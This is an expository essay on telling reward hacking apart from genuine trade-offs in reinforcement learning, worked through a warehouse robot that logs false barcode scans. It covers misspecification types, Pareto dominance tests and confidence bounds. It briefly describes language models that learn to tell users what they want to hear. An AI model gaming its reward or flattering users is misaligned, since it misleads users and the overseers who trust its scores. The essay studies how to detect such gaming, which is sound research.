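People can also leave safety off the list, and then A dominates the base policy and appears to have made nothing worse. Or they can keep adding quantities, such as the number of minutes the robot stands still, until each policy is ahead on at least one of them and no policy dominates any other. Dating the list before training stops people from choosing the components to fit the result, though it doesn't make the list correct.

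### A rule for admitting components

A reasonable rule is to count something as a real objective only if the company wants it for its own sake. To test a candidate, the company can imagine two shifts that are equal on every other component and on the quantity that each proxy term stands for, and ask whether it would pay anything for more of the candidate. If two shifts deliver the same parcels on equally safe floors, nobody would pay extra for the one with more scans, so scans are not a real objective. Deliveries, which scans stand for, have to be held equal because more scans usually mean more deliveries, and scans would wrongly pass the test if only safety were equal.

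Knox and colleagues similarly distinguish true attributes of a task from shaping terms, which reward behaviour that designers believe will help. Of the 19 driving publications, 13 clearly included shaping terms, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Changing lanes can be the safest way to avoid a pedestrian, so staying in lane isn't valuable in itself. In one of the studies, the researchers reported that their cars took poor lines around the track partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

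We separate the two kinds of term because they behave differently when training succeeds. Fuel cost and collisions both matter for their own sake, so an agent that accepts more of one to reduce the other may improve the overall result. If the weights are right, successful optimisation won't reduce the total. But a shaping term can rise while the total falls, even if the designers weighted the true attributes correctly. Real components don't guarantee a good result if the weights are wrong. For example, A has no false scans but still lowers G, because the scan count gives safety no weight.

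The rule shouldn't be taken literally, because it would then exclude deliveries, which the company wants only because customers pay for them. Deliveries pass the test as long as revenue isn't on the list. If the company adds revenue and holds it fixed, extra deliveries may be worth nothing, in which case it should take deliveries off the list. Whether something counts as a component depends on what else is on the list, so the company should test the list as a whole.

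Reward components can also overlap. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalizes both collisions and repair costs, and so counts damage to the car twice. Removing either penalty entirely would leave something out, because collisions can also injure people and repair costs also include ordinary wear. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into its parts and removing the one that repair costs already cover.

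The case is harder if customers use the scans to track their parcels. The company then wants the scans to provide an accurate record for each parcel, but scanning a parcel again when it hasn't moved doesn't make its record more accurate. The company should therefore include "parcels with an accurate record" as a component and continue to exclude the raw scan count.

The record should allow amendments, because no company will think of everything in advance. Dharna and colleagues observe that designers often recognise a flaw in an objective only later, and they advise against trusting a new objective even after extensive testing. The risk is that designers amend the record until the results look good. All eight of the research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues accept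 such revisions to shaping terms, but they accept changes to the reward itself only if the agent's behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of what the task requires. For instance, if the company hears the robot racing about at night and realises that it also cares about noise, it can add noise as a dated amendment, report the result under both the old and the new list, and use only the new list for the next run.

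### Three kinds of misspecification

Once the record is complete, the company can compare it with the proxy to predict what might go wrong. Pan and colleagues distinguish three ways a proxy can differ from the true reward. Researchers still use this scheme, for example in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*.

Their example of misweighting is a traffic proxy that, compared with commute time, puts too little weight on acceleration, which affects carbon emissions. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of average commute time. In a scope error, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or period. For example, a city that monitors congestion only on its highways may push traffic onto local streets.

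| Kind of error | Version in the warehouse | What to expect after training |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The reward is D + 0.5S instead of D + 1.5S | Deliveries really rise and safety falls, as in A |
| Ontological | The reward counts scans instead of deliveries | Scans may rise without deliveries, as in C |
| Scope | The reward counts safety only in the main aisle | The main aisle stays safe and the side aisles become dangerous |

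These are expectations, not certainties. A reward that counts scans has an ontological error even if the robot learns A, where every scan is genuine. The error means that the number of scans can differ from the number of deliveries, but whether it does depends on what the robot can do and what it learns in training.

The classes also overlap. In Pan and colleagues' epidemic setting, the true reward balances health, economic and political costs. They classify a proxy that underweights health as misweighting and one that ignores political cost as ontological, but ignoring a cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If designers gradually lowered the weight on political cost, the error would change class only when the weight reached zero, although the trained policy might hardly change at that point.

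A scope error can be either exploitation or a trade-off. Suppose highway traffic really speeds up because some of it has moved to local streets. If the city meant its highway sensors to stand for congestion everywhere, the score has risen without a matching gain in the intended quantity, which is exploitation. If the city had listed highway congestion and street congestion as separate components, the same result would be a trade-off. The sensor readings are identical in both cases, so researchers can tell them apart only from a record of what the city intended.

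### The case that the distinction is only one of labels

If omitting a component is the same as giving it a weight of zero, perhaps every fault in a proxy is a wrong weight. If F is the number of scans without a delivery, then L = D + F, and the proxy and the held-out objective differ only in their weights.

| Quantity | Weight in the proxy L | Weight in the held-out objective G |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels delivered, D | 1 | 1 |
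| Floor safety, S | 0 | 1.5 |
| Scans without a delivery, F | 1 | 0 |

Described this way, A and C are the same kind of failure. In A the robot gave up safety, which the proxy undervalued, and in C it gave up deliveries to produce false scans, which the proxy overvalued. The company lost 2 points of G in both cases, so "trade-off" and "exploitation" might seem to be two names for optimising the wrong weights.

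The best-known formal model of harm from leaving things out of an objective lends this view some support. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by n attributes, x₁ to xₙ, each with a minimum value. A person's utility U rises with every attribute. A resource limit, K(x) ≤ 0, restricts which combinations are possible. K also rises with every attribute, so increasing any of them uses up resources. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with only some attributes and omits the rest, and the robot moves the world step by step towards the highest proxy value it can reach.

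Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the state couldn't be final, because the robot could get a higher score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

Their example is a recommender system whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero. Maximizing the proxy then gives about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 because revenue and engagement really do increase, but utility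 falls from 20 to 14.1.

The exchange gets worse as it continues. When revenue and engagement are at 7 and the other two are at 1, a small further gain in revenue reduces well-being by about seven times that gain. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, the system began with high diversity and well-being. Utility rose, levelled off and then fell, ending below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

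They also prove when the harm has no limit. For any utility level, however low, optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push utility to that level or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each utility level, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. One sufficient set of conditions uses an attribute's sensitivity, the utility it adds per unit of resource:

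(∂U/∂xᵢ) / (∂K/∂xᵢ)

As each attribute grows, its sensitivity must never increase and must shrink towards zero. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and each additional unit of an attribute must use more than some positive minimum of resources.

So a proxy that correctly measures everything it includes can still lead to disaster, which is a good reason not to treat "only a trade-off" as reassurance. But the model doesn't show that C is the same as A, because C can't occur in it. The proxy measures its attributes without error, and the person's utility rises with every attribute. Representing C would require adding false scans as an attribute, and the company would then have to want them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention omitted features and reward loopholes as separate problems when they review earlier work.

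In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an agent that divides limited effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which are evaluated. They conclude that the agent neglects the unevaluated dimensions, and that reward hacking in general is a structural result of finite evaluation that no patch will remove. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) earlier compared faulty rewards to contracts and urged researchers to treat misspecification as fundamental, not merely as poor engineering.

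Wang and Huang measure distortion with an index for each dimension. For a dimension that the evaluation covers, it is

λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

Here r is the dimension's weight in the evaluation, w is its true weight and λ is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. For an uncovered dimension, the index is 1 − λ. With λ at 0.8, deliveries in the warehouse have an index of 1 and safety has an index of 0.2, which correctly predicts that the robot will neglect safety. False scans have a true weight of zero, so calculating their index would require dividing by zero. Wang and Huang avoid this by assuming that every dimension has a positive true weight, but one of their own examples doesn't fit that assumption. They explain needlessly long answers as overinvestment in a "length" dimension by an agent whose designer values conciseness, but such a designer gives extra length a weight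 of zero or less.

Both models include something like the admission rule, since every attribute or dimension in them is something people want more of. The relabelling at the start of this argument works only if F is added to the list without satisfying that rule.

### Gaming and improvement

The opposing view is that A and C differ in what the robot's behaviour causes. The clearest statement of this view comes from research on strategic classification, which studies how people change their behaviour in response to an algorithm that makes decisions about them. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) call a response an improvement if it changes the target, which is what the algorithm is meant to predict, and gaming if it changes only the prediction.

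The running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn of this may contribute more, which improves their skill only if contributing makes people better engineers. If better engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without improving their skill. Both explanations fit the same correlation between skill and contributions, and they differ only in whether contributing causes skill to improve.

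For a decision rule f and a target Y, Miller and colleagues define the improvement that f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

They say that f encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. With deliveries as the target, the warehouse policies score +4 for A, +1 for B and −2 for C. These scores separate A from C, which the returns on L and G could not do. But because the definition uses an average, it also classes B as improvement, although a third of B's scans are false. To detect a mixture of improvement and gaming, a company has to compare the gain in deliveries with the gain in scans.

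Whether a policy counts as gaming also depends on the target. If the target is G, all three policies score −2 and count as gaming. The causal criterion doesn't replace the record, because it distinguishes A from C only if the company has said that scans are a proxy for deliveries and not for everything it values.

A proxy that rewards only a sign of the target, rather than a cause of it, can still improve the target, so checking which one it rewards doesn't settle whether it counts as a real objective. A scan is an effect of a delivery, yet rewarding scans under policy A produced more deliveries. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a classifier that uses only an effect of the target still leads people to improve, because changing the cause and the effect together takes less effort than changing the effect alone. In the warehouse, if rescanning a parcel took longer than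 delivering a new one, making real deliveries would be the fastest way to raise the scan count.

Applying the criterion therefore requires knowing how the behaviour affects the target. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem, and *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) adds that this takes assumptions about the causal structure. Researchers who run a proxy experiment in a simulator can often read the number of deliveries directly or disable rescanning and train again, but such checks are rarely possible for people who study hiring or lending.

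Miller and colleagues also warn that "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually from the point of view of whoever runs the system, though an applicant who polishes a CV may have a good reason to do so. For a trained robot, it is enough to check whether the intended quantity changed, which is the neutral part of the criterion.

Supporters of the labels view sometimes use a causal test themselves. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute reward hacking to the compression of complex human goals into simple scores, which covers both omitted goals and false measurements. Yet they define its most common form by traits, such as wordiness, that correlate with high scores but have no causal connection to success at the task. By that definition C is a hack and A is not, since deliveries are part of the warehouse task.

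### Which repair would work

Apart from the causal argument, the company can ask what it would have to change in each case. For A, new weights are enough when deliveries and safety are both measured. For C, changing the weight on safety doesn't help, because C scores 4 points more than the base policy under a reward of L + vS, whatever v is. To fix C, the company has to measure deliveries better.

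This shows the main weakness of the labels view. The barcode reader reports only L, so the robot's trainers can't penalise F without another way to count deliveries. Describing C as a wrong weight on F hides this, because it suggests that they only need to set that weight to zero.

Even so, if changing the weights on the objectives stops a behaviour, that doesn't always mean the behaviour was a trade-off. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) describes a student who divides limited effort among studying, cheating on a test and copying homework. The teacher sees only the test and homework scores. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 marks to the homework and an hour of studying adds 2 marks to each. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating than by studying. If the test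 and the homework count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 marks in total, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 3. The new weights stop the cheating, even though cheating is plainly a false sign of learning and not a trade-off.

Now suppose studying adds only 1 mark to each score per hour. The student can get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, with 20 minutes to spare. No choice of weights will make the student study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no other grading rule based on those two scores will either, as long as higher scores never lower the grade. The teacher needs another measurement, such as an oral exam.

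Their general result is that no such rule can encourage the wanted effort if the agent can replace it with a smaller amount of other effort and do at least as well on every measured feature. Otherwise, some set of weights will. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) notes that this model covers scoring but not pass-or-fail decisions, assumes linear costs, and doesn't allow for agents with incomplete information about the rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the agent finds its best response. Reinforcement learning may not find it, so a repair that should work in theory still needs to be tested in a training run.

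The test can also mislead in the other direction. If the warehouse has no way to measure safety, the company must install a sensor before it can repair A by changing weights, even though every scan under A was genuine. The diagnosis depends on what the new instrument measures. A second count of deliveries repairs a faulty measure of something already in the proxy, whereas a safety sensor adds a component that the proxy left out.

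The labels view is strongest when nobody has decided what the proxy was for. Wang and Huang discuss language models that learn to tell people what they want to hear, because human raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing but wrong one. Suppose such a model leaves its users more satisfied but less well informed. If its developer wants satisfied users for their own sake, the model has traded accuracy for satisfaction. If the developer used satisfaction only as a sign that the answers were good, the model has exploited a proxy. User surveys and accuracy checks would give the same results in both cases. The developer can defend recording satisfaction as either an objective or a proxy, but has to choose before seeing what the model learns.

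## Testing whether a better compromise was available

Once the warehouse company has listed deliveries and safety as its objectives, it can look for a policy that dominates the robot's, meaning one that does at least as well on both and better on at least one. If it finds one, the robot's behaviour is a bad compromise however the company weighs safety against deliveries. Otherwise, whether the compromise is bad depends on the company's priorities.

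Most of the methods for this test come from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where researchers usually want a range of good policies to choose from. Using these methods to judge one suspect policy takes five steps.

1. Keep the learning algorithm, network size and amount of training that produced the suspect.
2. Train comparison policies on several weightings of the components and on the held-out objective itself, repeating each with several random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in training).
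3. Run every finished policy afresh, without further training, and record its average score on each component.
4. Plot the scores with one axis per component, and check whether any policy dominates the suspect.
5. If none does, work out which weights would make the suspect the best policy in the set, and compare them with the weights in the company's record.

The first step is needed because a comparison policy with ten times the training might dominate the suspect policy for that reason alone. The third is needed because, as Hayes and colleagues warn, a learning algorithm's own estimates of how well a policy does can be noisy or systematically wrong. They recommend a separate, thorough evaluation before choosing a policy.

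In the second step, the comparison policies train on measurements withheld from the suspect policy, so they may learn to exploit those measurements too. In *Correlated Proxies*, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward in four of their five settings. They left out the fifth, a language model, because they found that with enough optimisation a policy could hack that reward as well. In the warehouse, a comparison robot that had learned to fool the safety sensor would appear to dominate policies that are actually no worse.

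### The warehouse comparison

Suppose the company's comparison runs produce three policies. Each pair of numbers in the table gives parcels delivered, then floor safety.

| Policy | Parcels delivered, D | Floor safety, S | G = D + 1.5S | Policies that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison (9, 1), same scores as A | 9 | 1 | 10.5 | None |
| Comparison (7, 4) | 7 | 4 | 13 | None |
| Comparison (4, 6) | 4 | 6 | 13 | None |
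| Base | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | None |
| B | 6 | 3 | 10.5 | (7, 4) |
| C | 3 | 5 | 10.5 | Base and (4, 6) |

B and C are bad compromises. Policy (7, 4) delivers one more parcel than B and scores one point higher on safety. The base policy already dominated C, and (4, 6) now does too. No policy in the set dominates A, because no other policy delivers nine parcels.

To find the priorities that would justify A, give deliveries a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w. A does at least as well as (7, 4) when

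9w + (1 − w) ≥ 7w + 4(1 − w)

which simplifies to w ≥ 0.6. Beating the other two policies takes a weight of only 0.5, so A is the best of the set whenever deliveries carry at least 0.6 of the total weight. These are its implied weights. The company's own objective, D + 1.5S, gives deliveries 1 out of 2.5, or 0.4.

| Weight on deliveries | Value of a safety point, in parcels | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
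| 0.6 or more | Up to 0.67 | (9, 1), or A |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.67 to 1.5 | (7, 4) |
| 0.4 or less | 1.5 or more | (4, 6) |

The company's record allowed a safety point to be worth anything from 1.2 to 2 parcels, which puts the weight on deliveries between 0.33 and 0.45. A is the best policy only when that weight is between 0.6 and 1, so it would be reasonable for someone who cared more about deliveries, but not for this company. The weight used in training can't be inferred from A, because every value from 0.6 to 1 leads to the same policy. No positive weights make B or C the best, because for each of them another policy scores better on both deliveries and safety.

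Comparing a policy suspected of reward hacking with the policy it started from can't show whether a better compromise was available. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator solely to raise its score from CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches its caption. After 400 steps, the CLIP score rose by 7.27% and a second measure of alignment with the text by 6.16%, while two measures of human preference fell by 2.78% and 4.38%. Neither the original generator nor the trained one dominates the other on these four scores. But Ba and colleagues explain that scores can often improve together when a system is far from the frontier, and that conflicts become unavoidable only near it. Another generator might have gained as much on CLIP without losing anything on human preference, and only comparison runs could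 show whether this was possible.

### What a sweep of weights can miss

Researchers usually get comparison policies from a weight sweep, in which they train a separate policy on the weighted sum of the objectives for each weighting. This can waste a lot of training because many weightings can favour the same policy. If the company tried eleven weights on deliveries, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, four of the runs would favour (4, 6), four would favour (9, 1), and only the run at 0.5 would clearly favour (7, 4). The runs at 0.4 and 0.6 would be ties.

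In a water reservoir simulation, Hayes and colleagues drew 30 weightings of the objectives at random from the full range and trained a policy on each. The vast majority of the policies had almost the same scores. A single run of a method that rewards variety among policies gave a much more even spread. A sweep over weights therefore needs a check on how the resulting scores are spread, because covering the full range of weights doesn't guarantee a varied set of policies.

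At the ends of the range, where one weight is zero, the weighted sum can pick a dominated policy. With no weight on deliveries, a robot that delivers two parcels at a safety of 6 ties with (4, 6), although (4, 6) dominates it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that the best policy for a weighted sum is always on the frontier if every weight is above zero. The company should therefore use 0.05 instead of 0 as its lowest weight.

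A sweep of the weights cannot find some frontier policies, including the base policy. On a weighted sum, the base policy matches or beats (4, 6) only when the weight on deliveries is at least 0.5, and matches or beats (7, 4) only when that weight is at most one third. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the base policy never has the highest weighted sum, even though no single policy in the table dominates it. On a plot, it lies slightly below the straight line from (4, 6) to (7, 4), in a dip that researchers call a concave stretch of the frontier. Maximizing a weighted sum selects the point that sticks out furthest in some direction, which is never a point in a dip.

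*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) used a concave version of a standard test, a submarine treasure hunt like the one Mone and colleagues used. A linear sweep with 11 weightings failed to find the policies in the concave areas of the frontier. Pareto Q-learning, which stores every non-dominated list of returns for each action, found all but one of the frontier's points. However, Hayes and colleagues note that such methods have mostly been limited to problems small enough to store in a table.

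Concave stretches are a problem only if each policy must be deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose the robot tosses a coin at the start of each shift and follows (7, 4) on heads and (4, 6) on tails. On average it delivers 5.5 parcels with a safety of 5, which dominates the base policy. Mixing two policies this way can produce any point on the straight line between them, which fills in every dip. Qiu and colleagues prove that with randomised policies the achievable scores form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dips, so every frontier policy is optimal under some weighting. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same property to defend linear weights. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy for each weighting, which may not happen with a neural network.

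Whether the company should count mixtures depends on which outcomes it can accept. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a dam policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir, which nobody should accept however good its average. Patients would probably also object to having their medicine chosen at random. If the warehouse has promised its customers at least five parcels on every shift, the coin toss breaks that promise about half the time, while the base policy keeps it. The company should therefore record whether it cares about averages or about every shift.

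When mixtures are ruled out, a different scoring rule can select policies in the dips. Chebyshev scalarisation takes a policy's shortfall from the best known score on each component, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and scores the policy by the largest result, with lower being better. The best known scores in the warehouse are 9 parcels and a safety of 6, so the base policy falls short by 4 and 1. With weights of 0.2 on deliveries and 0.8 on safety, its largest weighted shortfall is 0.8. The base policy wins because the figure is 1.0 for (4, 6), 1.6 for (7, 4) and 4.0 for (9, 1).

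The Chebyshev rule is harder to train on because standard algorithms assume that a policy's score is a sum of rewards over time, and the largest shortfall isn't such a sum. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) used an algorithm designed for such rules and kept an archive of every non-dominated policy it found during training. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, the Chebyshev rule found several of the points that the linear sweep missed, but far from all of them.

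Constrained training fills gaps more directly, by maximising one component while keeping each of the others above a set minimum. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *C-MORL*, first train a few policies on fixed weightings. They then pick the policies with the most empty space around them on the plot and train each one further on a single objective, with minimums set for the rest. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) similarly looks for the largest gaps in an estimated frontier and fine-tunes the policies next to them.

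An older approach divides the whole space into a grid of floors and solves a separate problem for each cell. With nine objectives and ten levels for each floor, this means solving a hundred million problems. Liu and colleagues avoid the grid and report results with up to nine objectives.

Floors are useful for judging a suspect because the company can set them at the suspect's own scores. For B, it would maximise deliveries while keeping safety at 3 or more. Policy (7, 4) meets that floor and delivers more than B's six parcels, so B fails. For C, the floor is a safety of 5, and the base policy meets it while delivering more than C's three parcels. For A, the company would search for a policy that delivers more than nine parcels with a safety of at least 1, and then for one with a safety above 1 that delivers at least nine parcels. If both searches fail, the company has better grounds for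 calling A undominated than it would after a general sweep, because the searches were confined to the only region where a dominating policy could be.

### Splitting the shortfall

The best G in the comparison is 13, and A, B and C each fall 2.5 short of it. Part of a shortfall may be recoverable, in the sense that the company could get it back by switching to a policy that is no worse on any component. The rest is due to weighting, since recovering it means giving up some of one component for more of another. If G_best is the highest G in the set and G_dom(π) is the highest G among the policies that dominate π (or G(π) itself if there are none), then

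G_best − G(π) = [G_dom(π) − G(π)] + [G_best − G_dom(π)]

The first bracket is the recoverable part and the second is the part due to weighting.

| Policy | G | Best policy that dominates it | Recoverable | Due to weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 | None | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 10.5 | (7, 4), with G = 13 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | 10.5 | (4, 6), with G = 13 | 2.5 | 0 |

For C, it matters that the formula uses the best dominating policy, because switching from C to the base policy would recover only 2, and the remaining 0.5 would appear to come from the weighting.

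The split also depends on how much a safety point is worth. Across the company's range of 1.2 to 2 parcels per point, A falls short by 1.6 to 5 parcels, none of it recoverable. For B and C, the recoverable part is 2.2 to 3 parcels. The part due to weighting is no longer always zero, but it never exceeds 1 for B or 0.6 for C. The contrast between A and the other two therefore doesn't depend on the exact figure of 1.5.

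The cause of the base policy's shortfall of 0.5 depends on whether the company would choose between policies at random. If only single policies count, none dominates the base policy, and the whole 0.5 is due to weighting. If the company accepts a coin toss between (7, 4) and (4, 6), which has a G of 13, the whole 0.5 is recoverable.

No published measure seems to divide a shortfall in this way. The nearest is the Pareto suboptimality gap, which Qiu and colleagues adapt to reinforcement learning. It is the smallest amount that must be added to each of a policy's scores so that no frontier policy is ahead of it on all of them. The gap is 0 for A and 1 for both B and C, because one more parcel and one more point of safety would turn B into (7, 4) and C into (4, 6). The gap doesn't depend on the weights, but it depends on the units because it adds the same number to parcels and to safety points.

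The gap can also be zero for a dominated policy. If the company had never found (4, 6), the only policy dominating C would be the base policy, which is no safer than C. C's gap would then be 0, even though switching to the base policy would recover two parcels with no loss of safety.

Neither measure detects false scans. B and C get the same split, although a third of B's scans are false and two-thirds of C's are. A robot that delivered six parcels at a safety of 3 and logged six scans, one for each, would also get the same split as B. Only comparing the scans with a separate count of delivered parcels would distinguish that robot from B.

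### How far to trust an estimated frontier

One counterexample is enough to show that a policy is dominated, but to show that it is undominated, the company would have to rule out every achievable policy, including those it never trained. In practice, a policy is called undominated when nobody has found a better one.

One failed training run can change the result. Suppose the run that should have produced (7, 4) got stuck, and the company has only (9, 1), (4, 6) and the base policy. No single policy in that set dominates B. The best G is still 13, thanks to (4, 6), so B's shortfall is still 2.5, but all of it now counts as weighting and none as recoverable. B has become as respectable as A because of a fault in somebody else's training. (A coin toss between (9, 1) and (4, 6) would still dominate B, which is another reason to decide about mixtures beforehand.)

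Hayes and colleagues describe a measure of this kind of error, the additive ε-indicator, which is the smallest ε such that, for every policy on the true frontier, the estimated set contains a policy at most ε worse on each component. Without (7, 4), the warehouse set has an ε of 2, because the closest substitute is the base policy, which delivers two fewer parcels. An error of 2 is enough to hide the one-point margins by which (7, 4) beats B.

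The indicator requires the true frontier, which is rarely known outside test problems. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the true set typically intractable. The common substitute is to pool all available solutions and keep the non-dominated ones. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with the solutions from all its models and trials. A company can do the same with its sweep, constrained runs, old policies and saved snapshots. If the scores are accurate, pooling can only bring the estimate closer to the true frontier.

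Even a policy trained directly on the held-out objective may not reach the best G. In the tomato-watering gridworld in *Correlated Proxies*, training on the proxy alone gave a median true reward of 2.35, and training on the true reward gave 8.54. *Correlated Proxies* includes the second figure as an upper limit on performance, but a policy trained on the proxy with a penalty for straying from the situations the base policy usually visits scored 9.17. The shortfall from training on the proxy alone is therefore 6.19 when measured against the policy trained on the true reward, and 6.82 when measured against the best policy found. "Best G" should be the highest value in the pool, whichever reward the policy was trained on.

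Poor training can also make a policy look like it is reward hacking when it isn't. If its training stopped early, a comparison policy may dominate it only because that policy learned faster. To check this, the company can train another robot on actual deliveries for the same length of time. If that robot also ends up well inside the frontier, the learning algorithm is a more likely cause than the barcode reader. The company can also train the original policy for longer and see whether it moves towards the frontier.

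Conversely, an undominated policy may still be exploiting the proxy. Suppose a robot delivers nine parcels at a safety of 1, as A does, but passes three of them in front of the reader twice. It logs twelve scans, a quarter of them false, but the extra scans don't reduce deliveries or safety, so its scores match A's and no policy dominates it. A robot might also deliver nine parcels by throwing them, and the plot won't show the damage if the company didn't list undamaged parcels as a component.

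A longer list makes this second mistake less likely, but it also makes the test weaker. If the scores of two policies were independent random numbers, the first would beat the second on every component one time in four with two components, and one time in 512 with nine. Ba and colleagues found a similar decline when they measured how often a generated image beats the baseline on every score. Their method achieved this for 47.98% of images with two scores and 17.10% with four. With nine components, being undominated is therefore weak evidence that a policy is a good compromise.

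### Uncertainty in a dominance claim

So far we have assumed exact scores, but with a limited number of runs, one policy may seem to dominate another by luck. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* plots 95% confidence intervals for its measures of the whole frontier, but a claim about one suspect policy needs an interval for each objective in each comparison.

To test whether (7, 4) dominates B, the company can calculate one-sided 95% lower confidence bounds for the differences in average deliveries and average safety. If both bounds are above zero, it can claim that (7, 4) dominates. It doesn't need a stricter standard because it tested two components. If (7, 4) doesn't really beat B on both, the true difference on at least one is zero or less, and the bound for that component will be above zero at most 5% of the time.

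Suppose both scores vary from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 2. If the true difference is 1, then with 20 shifts for each policy the lower confidence bound will typically be just below zero, so the company can't claim dominance. With 100 shifts each, the bound will typically be about 0.5. Running both policies on the same sequence of orders usually narrows the interval further, because a busy day then affects both.

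Searching through many comparison policies calls for more caution. Out of 30 policies that are all slightly worse than the suspect, one or two may look better in a small sample. The company should pick the apparent winner from one batch of shifts and test it on a new batch. Policies on a pooled frontier need the same retest, because the frontier tends to include policies that scored well by luck.

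The base policy and C have the same safety, but no amount of data can prove that two averages are exactly equal. The company can instead set a tolerance in advance, such as 0.2 points of safety, and claim dominance if the lower bound is above −0.2 for safety and above zero for deliveries.

Failing to find a policy that dominates A is weak evidence that none exists when the data are noisy, because there may have been too few runs to reveal one. The company should show that A beats each rival on at least one objective. A delivers two more parcels than (7, 4), four more than the base policy and five more than (4, 6). If the lower bounds on all three differences are above zero, the company has shown that none of these rivals dominates A, though a policy it never trained still might.

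These intervals treat each policy as fixed, which is right for a question about the particular robot on the warehouse floor. To claim that rewarding scans generally produces bad compromises, we also have to account for differences between training runs, which extra shifts don't reduce. Suppose policies trained on the scan reward average the same scores as B, those trained on the comparison reward average (7, 4), and scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 on each component. The lower bound on a difference of 1 is then about −0.2 with five seeds for each reward and about 0.2 with ten.

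*Correlated Proxies* used five seeds and reported medians with standard deviations. For one method in the traffic setting, the median was −1.34 thousand and the standard deviation was 22.6 thousand, so at least one seed's result must have been very far from the others, which the median alone would not show.

Averaging over seeds can also give scores that no trained policy has. At the company's own weights, (7, 4) and (4, 6) tie, and Qiu and colleagues point out that a linear weighting gives no control over which of the tied policies training will find. Different seeds may therefore produce different policies. If half the seeds produce each one, their average is (5.5, 5), which appears to dominate the base policy. The company should plot every seed as a separate point and use the average only if it would be willing to choose between the two policies at random.

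## Testing whether the proxy's gain is real

The dominance test doesn't detect false scans. The company needs both the count at the loading bay (its same-quantity check) and the floor inspection (its other-quantity check) to learn whether the robot's extra scans are genuine and what was lost in getting them.

### Reading the two checks together

The table shows which explanation each combination of results favours when the proxy score has risen. For comparison, the base policy delivers 5 parcels at a safety of 5 and logs 5 scans.

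| Same-quantity check | Other-quantity check | What the results favour | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises as much as the proxy | Falls | Trade-off | A: 9 parcels, safety 1, 9 scans |
| Rises less than the proxy | Falls | Some of each | B: 6 parcels, safety 3, 9 scans |
| Flat or falls | Unchanged | Exploitation | C: 3 parcels, safety 5, 9 scans |
| Flat or falls | Falls | Exploitation, with harm to another component | 3 parcels, safety 2, 9 scans |
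| Flat or falls | Rises | Exploitation, with a gain elsewhere | 2 parcels, safety 7, 9 scans |
| Rises less than the proxy | Unchanged or rises | Partial exploitation, though the policy may be better overall | 6 parcels, safety 5, 12 scans |
| Rises as much as the proxy | Unchanged or rises | Real improvement | 9 parcels, safety 5, 9 scans |

More deliveries and less safety are evidence of a trade-off. But the drop in safety may not have contributed to the extra deliveries, so the company also looks for a policy that is just as fast and safer.

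The robot that delivers two parcels at a safety of 7 is the hardest to classify, because its proxy gain is false and it has also traded deliveries for safety. It stays in one place and rescans parcels, which endangers nobody but produces nine scans for only two deliveries. Its G of 12.5 equals the base policy's, so the held-out total doesn't reveal the false gain.

If both checks look good and the held-out score has still fallen, either that score includes something neither check covers or one of the measurements is wrong.

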